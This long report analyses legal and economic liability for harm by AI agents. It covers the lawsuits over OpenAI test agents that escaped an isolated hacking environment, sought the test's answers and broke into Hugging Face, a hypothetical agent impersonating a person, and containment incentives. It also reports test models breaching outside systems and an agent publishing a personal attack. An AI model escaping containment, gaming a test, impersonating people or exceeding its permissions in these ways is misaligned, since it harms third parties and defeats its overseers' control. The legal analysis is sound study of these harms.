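OpenAI's July incident has produced at least two lawsuits. Its AI agents were taking a hacking test in what should have been an isolated environment. They found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company. KQED also reports that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be seeking the test's answers and had accessed five customer datasets.

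This was hacking rather than impersonation of the Ortiz kind, although using someone's stolen login involves passing as an authorised user. The lawsuits still matter to impersonated people because the plaintiffs are asking a court to hold a laboratory responsible for something nobody there told its AI agents to do.

Hugging Face hasn't brought either claim. A New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", wasn't acting. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), CNBC reported that this appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

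Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out LASST's main argument. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices, and LASST says OpenAI engaged in one by breaking the state's hacking statute, section 502 of the Penal Code. LASST relies on the Unfair Competition Law because section 502 allows only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data to bring a civil claim. LASST also argues that it is unfair for OpenAI to leave others to bear the costs of its unsafe choices. It seeks an injunction (a court order to stop) and its legal fees, but not damages.

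Section 502 applies to someone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission, so LASST faces the same problem as Ortiz. It alleges that the AI agents themselves acted knowingly, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The court could accept the allegation about humans more easily, since it wouldn't need a new rule on the state of mind of software. LASST's best evidence for this allegation is the order of events. According to its complaint, the AI agents had already taken over an internal software tool by 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed on 10 and 11 July. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit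 Says*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of AI agents were "running amok". If that is true, it is strong evidence of negligence, but weaker evidence that anyone knew the AI agents would enter Hugging Face's computers.

LASST bases its allegation about the AI agents on their written reasoning. It cites a report by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that some of the agents had described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". A court that accepted Gervais and Nay's approach could treat this as evidence of knowledge and attribute that knowledge to OpenAI. But written reasoning is imperfect evidence. The Record notes that Anthropic's research has found it is often inaccurate, though METR's later work suggests that it can still be highly informative. AISI's records were mixed on whether its AI agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If an AI agent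 believed its victims were characters in a simulation, its reasoning would be poor evidence of an intent to defraud anyone.

LASST also cites AB 316, the California statute that bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, but the statute may help less than LASST hopes. It applies when AI has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and OpenAI can argue that its AI agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI can also deny that any employee knew about the access without claiming that the AI acted on its own.

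OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident and LASST's suit "completely without merit".

### California's lawsuit

The case that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November depends less on what anyone knew about Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its AI agents had escaped. A company that missed the signs, and so didn't know about the escape, could still have engaged in an unfair business practice.

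Bonta uses the Unfair Competition Law too, and adds public nuisance, meaning unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld a public nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous fits that reasoning, but it is much less certain whether a risk to computers everywhere resembles poisonous paint in particular houses.

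Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safety measures. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. As in the FTC's inquiry, humans made the statements at issue, so a court needn't decide what an AI agent intended.

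California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop these practices, remove the danger, repay money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted only the 80 lost-control incidents and held both OpenAI companies liable for each, the penalties would come to $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court also counted misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of its pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

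OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including by publishing reports and strengthening safeguards. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also reports that OpenAI has promised to keep working with Bonta's office, but the complaint accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation.

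Bonta repeated in his 22 November newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the state's case had barely begun by early December. The allegations in both lawsuits are unproved.

### Could these theories help an impersonated person?

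Only some impersonated people could use the hacking theory. Section 502 would cover an AI agent that broke into Ortiz's email account and wrote from there, but not one that wrote from a new address under her name, because that agent wouldn't have entered anything of hers. Opening an account in a false name against a website's rules probably isn't enough either. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a breach of a site's terms of use can't by itself support a claim under the federal hacking law.

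LASST's two-step method is more flexible, since a plaintiff can swap the hacking statute for another law, such as the FTC's impersonation rule.

| Theory | Who uses it against OpenAI | Use against a laboratory whose test impersonated Ortiz |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the hacking statute | LASST | Only if the AI agent entered her account or computer |
| Unfair business practice | LASST and California | Fairly good, if the laboratory ran risky tests on the open internet and left strangers to bear the cost |
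| Misleading claims about safety | California | Good for the state if the claims were false, but Ortiz never relied on them |
| Public nuisance | California | Weak for a single email, and Ortiz could sue only if she suffered a special kind of injury |

To have standing, meaning the right to bring the claim, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and others about the break-in, which may be enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that staff time an organisation spends responding to an unfair practice can count as lost money or property, as long as the time didn't go into the lawsuit. OpenAI will probably argue that LASST chose to hold the briefings, so any loss was voluntary. The US Supreme Court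 took a stricter view in a 2024 case about abortion pills, where it said that an organisation can't gain standing simply by spending money, but that rule governs federal courts.

Ortiz could establish standing more easily because she spent $10,000 clearing her name. She would still gain little, since private plaintiffs under this law can get an injunction or restitution but not damages. The laboratory never received her $10,000, so restitution would not cover it.

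Her position would be worse if the impersonation failed. Suppose the clerk notices the strange address, phones Ortiz and pays nothing. The customer has no fraud claim, because it didn't rely on the email, and no negligence claim, because it lost nothing. Ortiz could still sue for appropriation, which can compensate distress, but few lawyers would take a case over one unsuccessful email. Section 528.5 of the Penal Code doesn't require the impersonation to succeed, but only someone who has suffered damage or loss can bring a civil claim under it.

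California can seek penalties or an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law without proving that anyone lost money. Any penalties it won from a laboratory over the failed email would go to public funds, not to Ortiz. Attorneys general from fifteen states have jointly demanded answers from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

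## How is the loss divided among those responsible?

Dana Ortiz lost $10,000 and the customer lost $40,000. If a court held the laboratory, the software firm and Brook all liable for the email, it would have to decide how much each should pay and who would bear the unpaid share if one of them had no money.

Suppose, for illustration, that a jury assigned 30% of the fault to the laboratory, 50% to the software firm and 20% to Brook, although on the original facts the laboratory would probably not be liable in the US. If Brook still has the $40,000, the customer could recover it through restitution regardless of Brook's share of the fault, leaving only Ortiz's $10,000 to divide. But Brook may have spent the money and become insolvent (unable to pay its debts).

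### What happens when a company can't pay?

Most US states use comparative fault, under which a jury gives everyone who carelessly contributed to a loss, including the claimant, a percentage of the blame. If the clerk ignored an obviously odd email address and the jury put 10% of the blame on the customer, the customer would recover at most $36,000. In Alabama and a few other places, any carelessness by the clerk could defeat the customer's negligence claim completely.

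Under several-only liability, each company pays only its own percentage of the loss. Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole loss from any one of them. A company that has paid more than its share can claim the excess from the others as contribution.

| Who can still pay | Recovered under several-only liability | Recovered under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
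| All three companies | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The laboratory and the software firm | $40,000 ($15,000 from the laboratory and $25,000 from the firm) | $50,000 |
| Only the laboratory | $15,000 | $50,000, all from the laboratory |

Under several-only liability, Ortiz would receive $8,000 of her $10,000 if Brook were insolvent, and $3,000 if the software firm were insolvent too.

Joint and several liability protects her from this, but the companies that can still pay must cover Brook's missing $10,000. Courts often divide such a shortfall according to the remaining companies' fault. The laboratory would then pay $18,750 in total and the software firm $31,250. Massachusetts does not consider fault when dividing damages among liable companies, which normally pay equal shares.

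States also differ on when joint and several liability applies. Florida abolished it for most negligence cases in 2006. Texas generally applies it only to a defendant that is more than 50% responsible, so the software firm, at exactly 50%, would owe $25,000. At 51%, it could owe the whole $50,000. English law generally makes everyone who caused the same damage liable for all of it, and lets courts decide a fair contribution from each.

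### California's split rule

California once made every defendant at fault liable for the entire loss, however small its share of the blame, according to a 1992 state Supreme Court opinion archived on SCOCAL. In 1986 voters approved Proposition 51, which declared that defendants should pay "in closer proportion to their degree of fault" (quoted on Justia).

Proposition 51 changed the rule only for non-economic damages. Under the State of California's *Civil Code Section 1431.2* (2021), each defendant pays only its own percentage of these damages, which include compensation for emotional distress, humiliation and injury to reputation. Joint and several liability still applies to economic damages, meaning objectively verifiable losses of money. In a product liability case on Case.law, for example, the jury put 62% of the fault on a manufacturer, so the trial judge ordered it to pay 62% of the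 plaintiffs' non-economic damages but all of their economic damages.

The $10,000 Ortiz spent clearing her name should count as economic damages because she can prove it with bills, although the companies might argue that it compensates her for harm to her reputation. Suppose the jury also awarded her $20,000 for humiliation, and only the laboratory could pay. It would owe her the full $10,000 but only $6,000 of the $20,000, so she would collect $16,000 of the $30,000. The section covers only actions for personal injury, property damage or wrongful death. If a court decided that appropriation of identity was none of these, the laboratory could owe her all $30,000.

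A defendant that did wrong on purpose can't use the section to reduce what it pays. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (Chin, 2020), a man died after sheriff's deputies pinned him face down on the ground. The jury found that one deputy had committed battery but was only 20% responsible for the death. The California Supreme Court held that he could not reduce his liability for the $8 million in non-economic damages to that share. Brook might face the same result if its managers knew that the AI agent was posing as Ortiz and left it running. The laboratory, if it was merely careless, would still owe only 30%.

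Careless defendants can also argue that people outside the lawsuit were partly at fault. Chin describes an earlier case in which a machine's manufacturer paid less in non-economic damages because an injured worker's employer was partly at fault, although the worker couldn't sue the employer for negligence. A laboratory could make the same argument about a foreign government evaluator that is immune from suit in the US. If it succeeded, Ortiz would lose the evaluator's share of her compensation for humiliation.

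Several-only liability is fairer to the laboratory, which would otherwise pay for other companies' mistakes. But when a company is insolvent, someone else has to bear its share. Ortiz did nothing wrong, while the laboratory at least chose to do business with the software firm and could have checked the firm's finances or required it to carry insurance.

### What the developers' contracts change

Once a court has divided the loss, contracts between the companies can move it again. Developers' standard terms mostly move it towards their customers.

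OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, say that customers who use its AI agents are "responsible for actions they take and content they share". Customers must also give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and review the agents' actions and communications. Google's terms for access to its Gemini models similarly make the customer solely responsible for actions and tasks, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

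Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit what the company owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) give private users less protection. They make the user responsible for everything Claude does on the user's behalf, and cap Anthropic's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater.

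Developers offer business customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the cost of someone else's claim, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's indemnities cover only claims about intellectual property, such as copyright. They would not cover the deceived customer's claim in the Ortiz example or Ortiz's privacy claim. Even if Ortiz called hers a publicity claim, the developer could rely on exceptions, such as one for output that the software firm had combined with another company's technology. OpenAI also excludes its synthetic voice tool from its indemnity and forbids customers to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent.

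Customers give indemnities in return, and who pays for the Ortiz email could depend on their wording. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, the customer covered claims related to any application it built with OpenAI's models, which would clearly include a debt-collection agent. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). Another ConductAtlas summary reports a 12-month cap and an intellectual property indemnity.

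Anthropic's wording is narrower. Its business customers cover claims related to the data they put into the model, or to use that breaks certain Anthropic policies and restrictions. The software firm could argue that the model produced the false approval, that neither the firm nor Brook entered it, and that nobody used the model to impersonate anyone. Anthropic could reply that Ortiz's name came from the customer's data, or that an AI agent's conduct is part of the customer's use. The terms don't clearly resolve this.

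Suppose Brook is insolvent, and the software firm paid the laboratory $12,000 in the past year. If the claimants collected all $50,000 from the firm, the firm could normally recover $18,750 from the laboratory. A cap like Anthropic's would probably reduce that to $12,000. An indemnity like OpenAI's from 2025 might reduce it to nothing, and would let the laboratory recover the whole $50,000 from the firm if the claimants had sued the laboratory instead. However, California courts usually want clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence, so the laboratory might still have to pay its own share.

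If the software firm were insolvent too, the indemnity would be worthless. Under joint and several liability, the claimants could still collect $50,000 from the laboratory, which would have no one to recover it from.

None of these terms binds Ortiz or the customer, because neither agreed to them. Two companies can decide how to share a loss between themselves, but they can't take away a stranger's right to sue or force a stranger into private arbitration. Brook's own contract with the customer might limit what Brook owes if Brook was merely careless, but a California court wouldn't enforce a clause that excused Brook's own fraud.

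If Ortiz also has a personal account with the laboratory, the laboratory might argue that the account's terms require her to arbitrate her claim. Disney made a similar argument in 2024 against a widower whose wife had died after a restaurant meal, because he had once signed up for its streaming service. It dropped the argument after public criticism. The laboratory would have to explain how Ortiz's own account relates to an email from Brook's AI agent.

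The terms may still influence the percentages. The laboratory could show the jury that it had told the software firm to review the AI agent's messages. The firm could reply that the laboratory knew nobody could read thousands of emails an hour.

### Insurance

An insolvent company's liability insurer may still have to pay, so Ortiz should find out what insurance each company had. Many US businesses have commercial general liability insurance, which has traditionally covered physical injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes some defamation and privacy claims. Ortiz's claim might count as personal and advertising injury, but the customer's $40,000 financial loss probably falls outside all three.

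These policies usually exclude harm that the business knowingly inflicted. If a Brook employee had forged Ortiz's approval, Brook might therefore have had no cover. When an AI agent forges it unprompted, nobody at Brook has that knowledge. This lack of knowledge weakens some of Ortiz's claims, but it could have made it easier for Brook to get its insurer to pay.

New exclusions may rule out that possibility. The Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording that many insurers adopt, and since January 2026 it has offered them forms that exclude generative AI. Its *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a system that is trained on data and can create content such as text, images or code. That definition fits the model behind Brook's AI agent, and US courts often read "arising out of" broadly.

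A wider form also excludes bodily injury and property damage, according to the law firm Fenwick. Both forms are optional, but Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reported strong interest among insurers. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* says the industry has moved from discussing AI exclusions to implementing them. The Insurance Services Office also proposed an optional exclusion for punitive damages starting the same month, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). That could matter if the customer proved fraud.

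Businesses may be able to buy the missing cover elsewhere. *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, from the newsletter insuranceintel, predicts that AI risks will move to cyber insurance, specialist AI policies, and technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers financial losses from faulty technology services. The software firm should have errors-and-omissions insurance, which is probably the best source of money for a purely financial claim.

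The customer may have crime insurance that covers payments to impostors. The insurer could dispute the claim if the policy was written for human impostors. If the insurer paid, it could usually pursue the three companies in the customer's place.

### How would a court choose the percentages?

Comparative fault requires a jury to assign percentages of responsibility but gives it little help in choosing them when software took most of the steps. Two scholarly proposals are meant to make the choice less arbitrary.

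Mukherjee and Chang propose that the court map who influenced whom as a graph with arrows. Each arrow has a label, such as an instruction or a design choice, and a weight of heavy, moderate or light. The weight increases if the conduct the arrow represents gave the AI system a harmful goal, made foreseeable harm more likely or fell short of reasonable safety.

In a hypothetical example of a market report that led to mass copying, the developer had rewarded its system for gathering data quickly and had made legal compliance a lower priority. The developer's arrow is heavy because its own tests had shown the problem and its only safeguard was a simple list of blocked sites. A user who asked for an ordinary report gets a light arrow, but one who told the system to bypass a competitor's access restrictions gets a heavy one.

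In the Ortiz case, the software firm's arrow would be heavy if it could easily have locked the sender's name. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that one internal warning might justify a moderate weight, while repeated warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons would justify a heavy one. The laboratory's arrow might therefore be moderate if one of its testers had reported an impersonation. Brook's arrow would be light because it gave an ordinary instruction.

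That order fits the 50%, 30% and 20% in the example, but it would also fit 70%, 20% and 10%. The graph therefore helps a jury explain its ranking but not calculate the percentages. It also doesn't establish that better conduct would have prevented the email, which Ortiz must prove separately.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) begins with the harmful step and works through four questions that a court could answer from the AI agent's logs:

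- Did a human set a goal?
- Do the recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
- Was the act within the permissions that the AI agent had?
- Did the AI agent do something high-risk, such as affecting a third party or making a legal commitment, without asking for confirmation?

For the Ortiz email, the answers to the first two questions are clearly yes. Brook wanted an invoice paid, and the email was a means to that end. The AI agent had permission to send email but probably not to impersonate anyone, and nobody confirmed the message. Yao compares an AI agent that chooses an unauthorised means to an independent contractor. The user normally wouldn't pay unless it had controlled or approved the means, and the company that gave the AI agent so much freedom would be liable.

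If the AI agent had replaced Brook's goal with one of its own, Yao would free Brook from all liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

Yao applies the contractor comparison to a real case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao would hold the companies behind the agent mainly responsible if the agent had no spending limit and didn't have to ask before committing money. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given it general authority to make contracts.

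The contractor comparison is less convincing for Brook. People who hire independent contractors avoid liability partly because the contractor is a separate business that can be sued. The AI agent is not such a business, and Brook received the $40,000. If a court instead treated the agent like an employee, Brook would be liable because the email served its goal.

Yao also tends to treat the developer and the deployer together, so the method gives little guidance on how the laboratory and the software firm should divide their 80%. The graph is more useful for that. A court could use Yao's questions to decide the user's share of the blame and the graph to divide the rest. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the method against judges' decisions.

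### Who holds the evidence?

Both methods depend on records that Ortiz doesn't have. To weigh the arrows on a graph, a court would need design documents, the history of changes to the code, and reports from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Answering Yao's questions requires a complete log of the AI agent's instructions, actions and approvals.

| Evidence | Who probably holds it | What it could show |
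|---|---|---|
| Training records and test reports | The laboratory | Whether it knew that the model impersonated people |
| Design documents and permission settings | The software firm | Why the AI agent could write under any name |
| Log of tool calls and approvals | The software firm, and perhaps Brook | Which steps led to the email, and whether anyone confirmed it |
| Instructions and earlier emails | Brook | Whether Brook asked for or tolerated deception |
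| The email with its technical headers | The customer | Where the message came from |

The order of events matters when dividing the loss. In February 2026, for example, an AI agent wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly let it fix bugs and write a blog without reviewing the posts. In Yao's analysis, the operator authorised the general task, the agent then responded to the rejection with an attack, and nobody checked the post before it was published. A log could show whether the operator had seen warning signs, and so how much of the blame the operator should bear.

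The evidence may be deleted. Anthropic's terms treat a business customer's prompts and the model's responses as confidential, and require Anthropic to destroy them on request, with exceptions for backups and legal duties. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required OpenAI to delete a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ended, unless the law required OpenAI to keep it. If the software firm changed suppliers soon after the email, the laboratory's copy could be deleted.

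Ortiz should therefore quickly tell all three companies in writing to keep their records. In the US, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. Judges can also order a company not to delete data, as one did in May 2025 in newspapers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. Confidentiality clauses wouldn't stop Ortiz from getting the records, because both developers' terms allow disclosure that a court requires.

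Yao would go further and let courts presume the facts against a company that kept poor logs, or make it prove that it wasn't responsible. This would remove the advantage of keeping no records, but current federal procedure doesn't allow as much. When a party loses electronic evidence, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. The rule also covers only evidence that once existed, so it wouldn't apply to a software firm that never logged its AI agent's actions, though Ortiz could still argue that a careful firm would have kept a log.

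Even a complete log may not identify who is responsible. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical standards can show that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that permission was valid. They propose registering each AI agent to an identified person or company. Registration would have helped in the Fedora case, where nobody could tell who was running the AI agent. In the Ortiz case, the companies are known, and a registry entry wouldn't show whether Brook or the software firm had decided to leave the sender's name unlocked. Ortiz would need the settings history or testimony from whoever set up the system to establish that.

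## How does liability change what laboratories spend on containment?

On the original facts of the Ortiz example, the laboratory would probably owe nothing in the US. If its managers know that in advance, they have less reason to pay for containment. Containment means the technical and organisational measures that limit what an AI agent can reach and do, such as network limits, permissions, monitoring and a way to stop the agent quickly.

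Many economists see tort law mainly as a way to get people to minimise the combined cost of injuries and precautions against them, according to *Legal Theory*, an introduction to law and economics on a Harvard website. On this view, a laboratory can spend too much on containment as well as too little.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo. The man who was supposed to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He compared the burden of keeping someone aboard (B) with the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the loss if it did (L). Under this test, an owner who leaves a barge unattended is careless if B is less than P × L. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard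 during working hours.

Suppose AI agents running on a laboratory's model would impersonate 40 people a year, and each impersonation would cost its victims $100,000 in total. A containment system costing $2 million a year would reduce the number to 10. It would save victims $3 million a year, which is more than it costs, so a careful laboratory would buy it. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but it is a useful way to think about what reasonable care requires.

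For another $0.8 million, the laboratory could reduce the number of people its model impersonates each year from 10 to 5. That would save victims only $0.5 million, so the laboratory could reasonably decline.

| Yearly spending on containment | Impersonations | Victims' losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | $4 million | $4 million |
| $2 million | 10 | $1 million | $3 million |
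| $2.8 million | 5 | $0.5 million | $3.3 million |

### Shavell's comparison of negligence and strict liability

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out how a company that wants to save money would respond to each liability rule. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) writes the total cost as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that spending, and h is the harm. The best level of care, x\*, minimizes this sum. In the example, x\* is $2 million.

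Under strict liability, the laboratory pays for its containment and for all the harm, so its costs match the last column of the table. It spends $2 million because that is the cheapest option for the laboratory, and it is also the cheapest for everyone together.

Under negligence, a laboratory pays for harm only if it spent less on containment than the court requires. Suppose the court requires the $2 million system and victims trace every impersonation to the laboratory. The system would have prevented 30 of the 40 impersonations, so if the laboratory had not installed it, each victim could show a 75% chance that it would have prevented their loss. All 40 could win, and the laboratory would owe $4 million. With the system, the laboratory would owe nothing, so it would spend $2 million to avoid paying $4 million. The victims of the remaining 10 impersonations would bear the $1 million loss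 themselves.

Both rules therefore lead to the same spending on care, at least when courts make no mistakes, but they differ in how much risky activity takes place. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains this with drivers. Under negligence, a driver who takes proper care never pays for an accident, so he may drive on a whim, ignoring the risk each extra mile poses to pedestrians. Under strict liability, he would pay for every accident he caused, so he would drive only when the trip was worth more to him than the expected damages.

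Suppose a company gains b(z) from doing something z times. It would be best for society if the company stopped when the benefit of doing it once more, b′(z), fell to x\* + p(x\*)h, the cost of proper care plus the expected harm that remains despite it. Under a negligence rule, the company continues until b′(z) falls to x\*, because it doesn't pay for that harm.

Suppose the laboratory earns $2.5 million a year from selling its model for debt collection, before paying for containment or damages. Under negligence, it makes a profit of $0.5 million after buying the $2 million system and stays in the business, although the remaining impersonations cost other people $1 million. A court applying negligence is unlikely to say that the laboratory should have sold less. Under strict liability, the laboratory would also have to pay that $1 million and would lose $0.5 million, so it would have to raise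 its prices, find a cheaper way to prevent impersonation, or stop selling to debt collectors.

Liability would also reach deployers through prices. In Shavell's account, taxi companies that must pay for accidents charge higher fares, and passengers take fewer rides. A laboratory may not pass the cost on so directly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI said it wouldn't charge customers directly for its new monitoring. If laboratories absorbed damages too, deployers would have no price incentive to use risky AI agents less.

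Strict liability also affects precautions that a court can't easily check. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. At a laboratory, it might be how carefully engineers read overnight alerts. A jury can find out whether the laboratory had a monitoring system, but probably not how much attention the staff paid to it. Under strict liability, the laboratory has a reason to improve both.

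The argument for strict liability is weaker when victims can also prevent the harm. If Brook's customer could always recover the whole $40,000, its clerk would have less reason to phone Dana Ortiz before paying. The law can address this by reducing or refusing compensation to careless victims. But Shavell proved that no rule based only on the harm and on each side's care can get both sides to choose the right amount of activity. For example, pedestrians might walk too much if drivers paid for every accident. This problem doesn't matter much for Ortiz, because she was exposed to the harm only by having a name and a job, which nobody wants to discourage. She also couldn't have prevented the email, so her case is close to the one in which strict liability works best.

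Courts usually limit strict liability to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2019) argues against requiring the activity to be uncommon, because that leaves out dangerous work such as construction and transporting natural gas. The requirement could also exclude AI agents as more businesses use them.

### What if only one victim in five sues?

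So far the laboratory has paid whenever it was liable. Now suppose victims trace and sue over only one impersonation in five. Under strict liability the laboratory would expect to pay $0.8 million a year without containment and $0.2 million with it. The containment system would still save society $3 million, but it would save the laboratory only $0.6 million, much less than the $2 million it costs.

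If the laboratory also paid only half of each award and a deployer or an insurer paid the rest, its saving would fall to $0.3 million.

| Rule | Share of cases traced | Laboratory's cost without containment | Laboratory's cost with containment | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | All | $4 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Strict liability | One in five | $0.8 million | $2.2 million | No |
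| Strict liability, half of each award | One in five | $0.4 million | $2.1 million | No |
| Negligence | All | $4 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Negligence | One in five | $0.8 million | $2 million | No |

As tracing gets worse, the incentive to buy containment lasts slightly longer under negligence than under strict liability. The laboratory would buy containment under negligence if victims traced more than half the cases, but under strict liability only if they traced more than two-thirds. A laboratory that buys containment escapes all liability under negligence, whereas under strict liability it still pays for the 10 remaining impersonations. Negligence loses this advantage if the laboratory doubts that a court would accept its containment as good enough.

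A court could in theory restore the incentive by multiplying damages. With one case in five traced, it would multiply them by five, so that each successful claimant received $500,000. The laboratory would then expect to pay $4 million without containment and $1 million with it, and its $3 million saving would equal society's. If the laboratory bore only half of each award, the multiplier would have to be 10. A multiplier above about 3.3, or 6.7 if the laboratory bore half, would be enough to make it buy this particular system, but anything below the full 5 or 10 would leave it without enough incentive to buy every worthwhile system.

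US law makes such multipliers difficult to use. A claimant would normally need punitive damages to get more than her loss, and courts don't award those for ordinary carelessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. A multiplier of five would add four times the compensation, and a multiplier of ten would add nine times, which is close to the limit. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. A multiplier of five would come very close to doing so, because it charges the laboratory for four other victims who never identified it.

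The court would also need to know how many cases go untraced, and no good estimate exists for impersonation by AI agents. If victims actually traced half the cases, multiplying damages by five would make the laboratory pay two and a half times the harm it caused. The laboratory might then spend too much on containment or withdraw a useful product.

### Why the laboratory may not expect to pay

Tracing one case in five may be optimistic. In July, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. None of the affected organisations had noticed before Anthropic told them. One model's malicious software package was available for about an hour and ended up on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner. The affected organisations were technology businesses with better means of detection than most impersonated people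 have. Someone in Ortiz's position may learn only that a strange email went out in her name, and the email may not show that software wrote it or which laboratory's model the software ran on.

Victims who do find the laboratory may decide that suing isn't worthwhile. If a lawyer would charge Ortiz $15,000 to recover her $10,000, she would lose money even if she won. She could sue without a lawyer in one of California's small claims courts, which hear individuals' claims of up to $12,500. But those courts have no pretrial exchange of evidence, and without the AI agent's logs she would struggle to show why it sent the email. A class action spreads the cost of a lawyer over many claimants, but a court may refuse to allow one if every impersonation happened in a different way.

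The economic loss rule may matter more than any of this, because it can defeat a negligence claim even when the victim has identified the right company. A multiplier wouldn't help in that case, because there would be no damages to multiply. For an impersonation like the Ortiz email, US law may currently give the laboratory almost no financial reason to buy the $2 million system.

A company can also be judgment-proof, meaning that it couldn't pay the damages a court would award. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an AI agent will impersonate thousands of people at once and cause $1 billion of losses. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so a system that eliminated the risk for $2 million a year would be worth buying. But a start-up worth $100 million can't lose more than $100 million. Its expected payment is at most $1 million a year, so it would save money by taking the risk.

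The largest laboratories could easily pay for 40 impersonations, so this is mainly a problem with small deployers, people who build AI agents at home, and very large disasters. It can still affect laboratories. Expecting to pay damages gives a deployer a reason to look for a safer model and pay more for it, but a judgment-proof deployer lacks that reason, so a law that made only deployers liable might put little pressure on the laboratory. A company could also respond to liability by moving dangerous work into a small subsidiary. Ringleb and Wiggins found in 1990 that small companies had become more common in hazardous US industries as liability for long-term harm to workers grew.

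Insurers sometimes make up for a company's lack of money by requiring precautions or charging careless customers more. They can't do this for AI risks that their policies exclude.

### Can courts judge containment?

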